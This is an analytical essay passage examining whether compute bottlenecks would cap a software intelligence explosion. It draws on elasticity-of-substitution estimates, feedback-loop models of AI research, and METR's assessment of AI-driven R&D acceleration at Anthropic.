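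Whether millions of AI researchers could make fast progress on a fixed stock of chips depends on the algorithms. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, says a key crux is whether important improvements carry over from small models to large ones. Some may be useful only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms raise capability until A equals T, after which they have no effect without more chips.

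### Better researchers and other routes

Studies of factories measure what happens when a business hires more workers. AI researchers would also become smarter and think faster, and Davidson expects that to run into bottlenecks less quickly. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee, instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times as fast. This is above the ceiling of five that comes from a σ of 0.7 and equal weights, so either the guess or the ceiling is wrong. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but better judgment could plausibly help, since a good researcher avoids experiments that have no chance of working.

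Speed is a less convincing advantage. An AI that thinks a hundred times as fast as a person still has to wait for a training run to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Ho and Whitfill say that even infinitely many copies of a star researcher could not make infinite progress in five minutes, although the equation with E alone implies they could.

Davidson's objection to the factory estimates is harder to answer. The estimates typically come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods also tend to find a higher σ. One explanation, which Davidson takes from Charles Jones, is that businesses need time to invent methods suited to their new mix of inputs. Fast AI researchers might reorganize their work in days or weeks. A skeptic can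 reply that extrapolating so far beyond the data could make the estimate of σ too high as well as too low. Researchers may find plenty of ways to save compute at first and then run out, in which case σ would fall as labor grew.

Finally, Davidson suggests that AI progress may not depend on any one kind of experiment. AI could improve through better-designed small tests, better training data, or software that lets existing models use tools and work together. If any of these routes needs little compute, researchers can take it. Davidson credits Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research with an extreme example. With unlimited AIs, some could do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads instead of running the network. Davidson doesn't think this is practical. Since the AIs themselves run on chips, it would use far more compute than it saved.

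The more realistic routes may also allow only limited gains. If a program already runs a chip at half its maximum speed, optimization can at most double that speed. The routes may also depend on each other. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' examples, a system's total compute is the sum of what two processes use. If both use the same amount at first and AI reduces one to zero, the whole system becomes only twice as efficient. This would produce a burst of progress that ends when the other process accounts for nearly all the compute.

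### How likely, and how high is the ceiling?

Davidson puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion "despite compute bottlenecks" at 10–40%. He defines such an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute, which is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency, in less than a year without new hardware. Effective training compute has recently grown about tenfold a year from chips and software together, according to Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, so a rise of that size would take about five years at the recent rate. Software alone has improved about three- to fourfold a year, and would have to improve eight to ten times as fast to reach Davidson's threshold.

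This definition doesn't require progress to keep accelerating. In the earlier example with a σ of 1, growth slows from the first day, but efficiency still rises 100,000-fold in about ten and a half months. With a σ of 0.7 and equal weights, the ceiling of five rules out Davidson's explosion.

Davidson thinks ceilings that low are wrong. After talking to AI researchers about what they would do with unlimited help, he finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. He therefore favors values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 (σ between about 0.83 and 1). He argues that in this range compute would matter little until cognitive labor had grown about 100,000-fold. That understates the difference between the two ends of the range. With 1,000 times the labor, research is 32 times as fast at a ρ of 0 but only 10 times as fast at −0.2, which barely meets his own threshold. He acknowledges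 that a skeptic could accept a low ceiling.

Greenblatt's more basic objection is that the ceiling depends on where research stands today. Imagine a company with all of today's chips but only one researcher, who is no better than a typical employee and thinks ten times as slowly. The same formula would imply that unlimited superintelligent help could speed up this company's research only a few times, but real companies with the same chips already work far faster than that limit. The formula gives a low ceiling only if compute already limits research about as much as labor does, and Greenblatt sees no reason why today's companies should happen to be at that point.

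Davidson's defense is that companies pay very high salaries for good researchers, while those researchers keep asking for more compute, so both must be scarce. In the company with one researcher, extra chips would be almost worthless, so the weight on compute should be close to zero and the ceiling enormous. If companies spend their money sensibly, the weight today should be close to compute's share of research spending. With a σ of 0.7, the ceilings are as follows.

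| Compute's share of research spending | Highest possible pace, relative to today |
|---|---|
| Two thirds | 2.6 times |
| One half | 5 times |
| One third | 13 times |

Only the last of these allows Davidson's 100,000-fold gain, and only if new ideas barely get harder to find. Ho and Whitfill's guess of two thirds points to the lowest ceiling, so correcting the starting point may well strengthen the skeptic's case.

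Greenblatt also argues that history contradicts a low σ. Over about 13 years, the compute available for AI experiments grew by around eight orders of magnitude, while the number of people doing frontier research grew by three or four orders of magnitude at most. If the two were strong complements, labor should by now be the bottleneck, and companies should be spending a shrinking share of their money on compute. Davidson accepts this as a strong argument against the version of the formula that counts raw compute. It is weaker against the version that counts near-frontier experiments, because their number has not grown nearly as much.

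## What do measurements of AI research show about the compute limit?

### Two values of σ from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the history of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and looked at how the companies shifted between staff and compute as chips became cheaper relative to salaries. If a company minimizes its costs, then

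ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/p) + a constant

K/L is research compute per employee, w is the average wage and p is the price of compute.

With raw compute as the input, they found a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which means compute and labor are strong substitutes. They then used the number of near-frontier experiments as the input, estimated by dividing each company's research compute by the compute in its training runs. This gave a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is within one standard error of zero and can be treated as zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments grows too.

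In an invented example, one company's spending can support both answers. Suppose wages stay the same, compute becomes ten times cheaper, and the company gives each researcher 100 times as much of it. Compute's share of spending has grown as its price fell, so compute looks like a good substitute for labor, with a σ of ln 100/ln 10 = 2. But suppose the company's training runs also now use 1,000 times as much compute. An experiment that uses a fixed fraction of a training run's compute then costs 100 times as much, and each researcher can run only a tenth as many. Experiments' share of spending has grown as their price rose, so they look like complements to labor, with a σ of ln 10/ln 100 = 0.5.

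Whitfill and Wu don't know which version is right. They point out that if raw compute were the correct input, adding the size of training runs to the regression should not have changed the result, but it did. This test is weaker than it looks because they had no direct data on research compute. They relied on a press report that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training in 2024, and assumed the same ratio for every company in every year. Their figure for research compute is therefore training compute divided by three. Adding training compute to the regression puts the same numbers on both sides, which would probably change the result whichever version were true.

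The high estimate of σ is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. It falls to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu use only data from 2020 onward, and to 0.89 when they calculate the price of compute differently. The estimate for near-frontier experiments stays near or below zero in all their checks, but it depends more on the assumed ratio.

### How much compute goes to experiments

That ratio was probably far off, at least for OpenAI. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by You (2025) that final training runs took 10% of the company's research and development compute in 2024, while experiments took the other 90%. By that estimate, the ratio of experiment compute to final training compute was 9:1 instead of 1:3, which is 27 times higher. Part of the gap may come from definitions, since You counts any training that did not directly shape a released model as experimental. Other researchers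 have found similar proportions at Chinese companies and for the open OLMo 3 models.

An error of the same size every year would not affect the estimates of σ, because the constant in the equation would absorb it, but a ratio that changed over time would. In the invented example, if research compute had grown three times as much as assumed, the two values of σ would be 2.5 and 0.26 instead of 2 and 0.5. If it had grown a third as much, they would be 1.5 and 0.74. Whitfill and Wu warn that their estimate for near-frontier experiments could be badly wrong for this reason, since they in effect assume that the number of such experiments never changed.

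You's estimate also makes near-frontier experiments look less scarce. If the ratio of experiment compute to final training compute is 1:3, a company has enough compute for a third of one experiment as large as its final training run. At 9:1, it has enough for nine, or for 9,000 experiments a thousandth of that size. Devoting this much compute to experiments shows that they are valuable today, but it doesn't show how well a lot of extra thinking could replace them.

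### Taking compute away

Greenblatt has guessed that AI researchers with a tenth of the compute would work about 2.5 times more slowly. Since 10^0.4 is about 2.5, this implies that a 1% change in compute changes research output by about 0.4%. In a similar model by Greenblatt, which Tadepalli (2026) uses in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, the figure is 0.45%.

This elasticity of about 0.4 measures how much compute matters at present. It isn't σ, and several values of σ are compatible with it. If σ is 1, the guess implies a weight on compute of 0.4 and no ceiling. If σ is 0.7, the guess implies a weight of about 0.29 and a ceiling of about 19 times today's pace. The guess conflicts with the ceiling of five that comes from a σ of 0.7 and equal weights, because with those values a team with a tenth of the compute would work 4.2 times more slowly.

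Ho and Whitfill argued in 2025 that the debate needed experiments more than further theory. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill, describe several. A company could give its teams random amounts of staff and compute and compare their progress, although this would be expensive. Varying the amount of AI labor would be cheaper. The cheapest option would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

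The survey would be a poor way to estimate σ. With equal weights, doubling the staff speeds up research by 41% if σ is 1 and by 38% if σ is 0.7, and no manager can guess precisely enough to distinguish the two. Large cuts in compute would be more informative. According to the formula, a team with a hundredth of its usual compute has the same ratio of staff to compute as a team with its usual compute and 100 times the staff. The team with less compute would work 10 times more slowly if σ is 1, and 27 times more slowly if σ is 0.7. A company could test this on one small team if it gave the team enough time to adapt.

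### Software gains that need scale

Small experiments are most useful if improvements to small models also help large ones. Gundlach and colleagues (2025, cited by Cunningham and colleagues) estimated how quickly efficiency has improved in pretraining, when a model learns from a huge body of text. They found gains of about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year at the frontier, which compound to about 8-fold and 98-fold over five years.

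Some apparent software progress therefore depended on having more chips. Forethought allowed for this possibility when it lowered its range for r. But a company with a fixed stock of chips could still train models at today's frontier scale, so it would lose only the improvements that need larger models.

### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues also tried to measure the whole loop. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs, and multiply three quantities:

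- the returns to research effort, r, which they put at about 1
- the gain in research productivity from one more point of AI capability
- the gain in capability from better algorithms, which they put at 6.5

They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. A value of 6.5 means that a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points. Acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three exceeds 1, so each point of capability must raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the gain has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. The product is then

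1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.59

So a 1% gain in efficiency leads to a further 0.59%, which leads to another 0.34%, and so on, for a total of about 2.4%. The loop cannot sustain itself, but it amplifies progress from elsewhere. If staff, chips and training runs kept growing at their old rates and the 9% stayed constant, capabilities would eventually improve about 2.4 times as fast as they would without AI's help.

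The inputs are rough enough that the product could fall on either side of the threshold. The r of 1 assumes that efficiency triples each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency across all stages of training improves tenfold a year. That would raise r to about 2.1 and the product to about 1.2, above the threshold. On the other hand, OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share of research compute running internal coding models suggests that research inputs have recently grown much faster than threefold a year, which would lower r. Cunningham and colleagues leave this increase out because they think AI labor is still a small part of spending.

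They also find that the 9% has been rising, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. A shortage of experiments would lower the figure, because better models would then add less to research. The 9% applies to research at today's mix of labor and compute, and could be quite different at a company with a thousand times the labor.

### Anthropic's faster progress

The most detailed evidence from inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. Using Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, they found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives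 a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4.

METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, AI's help would make progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is the figure the AI Futures Project used in its forecasts. But outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning, because METR reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which readers would most need to judge the compute objection.

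METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence against the view that a compute shortage would stop the acceleration immediately. It is weaker evidence about whether a fixed stock of chips would limit acceleration, because Anthropic can buy more chips during that year.

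Growth in experimental compute could still have contributed to the acceleration. Tadepalli argues that if AI makes researchers k times as productive, their company has good reason to give them k times the compute for experiments. In Greenblatt's model, progress then becomes k^0.55 × k^0.45 = k times as fast, and compute accounts for 45% of the speedup. This lowers AI's own share of the acceleration from 80% to 44%.

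A company that could not get as many extra chips would have scaled up less, so 44% may be too low. The figure also depends on whether chips that became worth buying only because AI could use them are credited to AI or to compute. But a software intelligence explosion would have to happen without those extra chips. If AI and additional compute together made progress 1.7 times as fast, AI alone would have made it about 1.7^0.55, or 1.3, times as fast.

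Progress has also nearly doubled in speed before without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI dates an earlier 90% acceleration to April 2024, roughly when companies began to develop reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, so the new acceleration comes on top of most of the earlier one. Another new training method could still explain part of the new acceleration.

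Ramez Naam asked in September where the intelligence explosion was, and the public record gave some grounds for the question. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models could see an unchanged pace apart from one jump, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Including Anthropic's internal models makes the acceleration much clearer. METR's result therefore weakens the case that nothing unusual is happening, but a doubling is far from an explosion. The doubling still exceeded what some people who take fast takeoffs seriously had expected. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt, for example, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

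### What a twofold speed-up can show

The pace of progress can double without a self-sustaining loop. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a product of 0.5 is eventually enough. A doubling is also little evidence for or against a ceiling, because it could happen with or without one. The table uses the substitution formula with equal weights to show how much more labor a company would need to reach each research speed if its experimental compute stayed the same.

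| Research speed relative to before | Labor needed if σ = 1 (no ceiling) | Labor needed if σ = 0.7 (ceiling of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 times | 5.4 times |
| 3 times | 9 times | 26 times |
| 4 times | 16 times | about 200 times |
| 5 times | 25 times | more than 500,000 times |

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses the column without a ceiling. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. If capabilities improve twice as fast while training compute grows at its old rate, software must be improving more than twice as fast, and Cotra estimates two to three times as fast. That requires four to nine times the labor, and perhaps ten times by now, because the easier improvements have already been made. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a gain of about 12 times.

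Twelve times the labor would make research 3.5 times as fast if σ is 1, and 2.5 times as fast if σ is 0.7. Both results are near Cotra's range, and the staff's reports and METR's estimate are too imprecise to show which is right. More code is also not a reliable sign of more research labor. Cunningham and colleagues cite a company figure that engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day by the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but typing speed may never have been what limited the pace of research.

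The two columns differ clearly only at around four times the old speed. The argument from copies also assumes that AI can do the research by itself. Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people. But researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life", which suggests this may change soon.

Mathematics provides a test of Naam's doubts about the power of large numbers of agents working together. In September 2026, as Live Science reported, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours. This shows that thousands of copies can do more than repeat each other's work. But the agents needed chips only to think, and a computer could check their finished proof. They did not have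 to train a large model to find out whether an idea worked, so their success is weak evidence of what 10,000 AI researchers could do with too few chips for their experiments.
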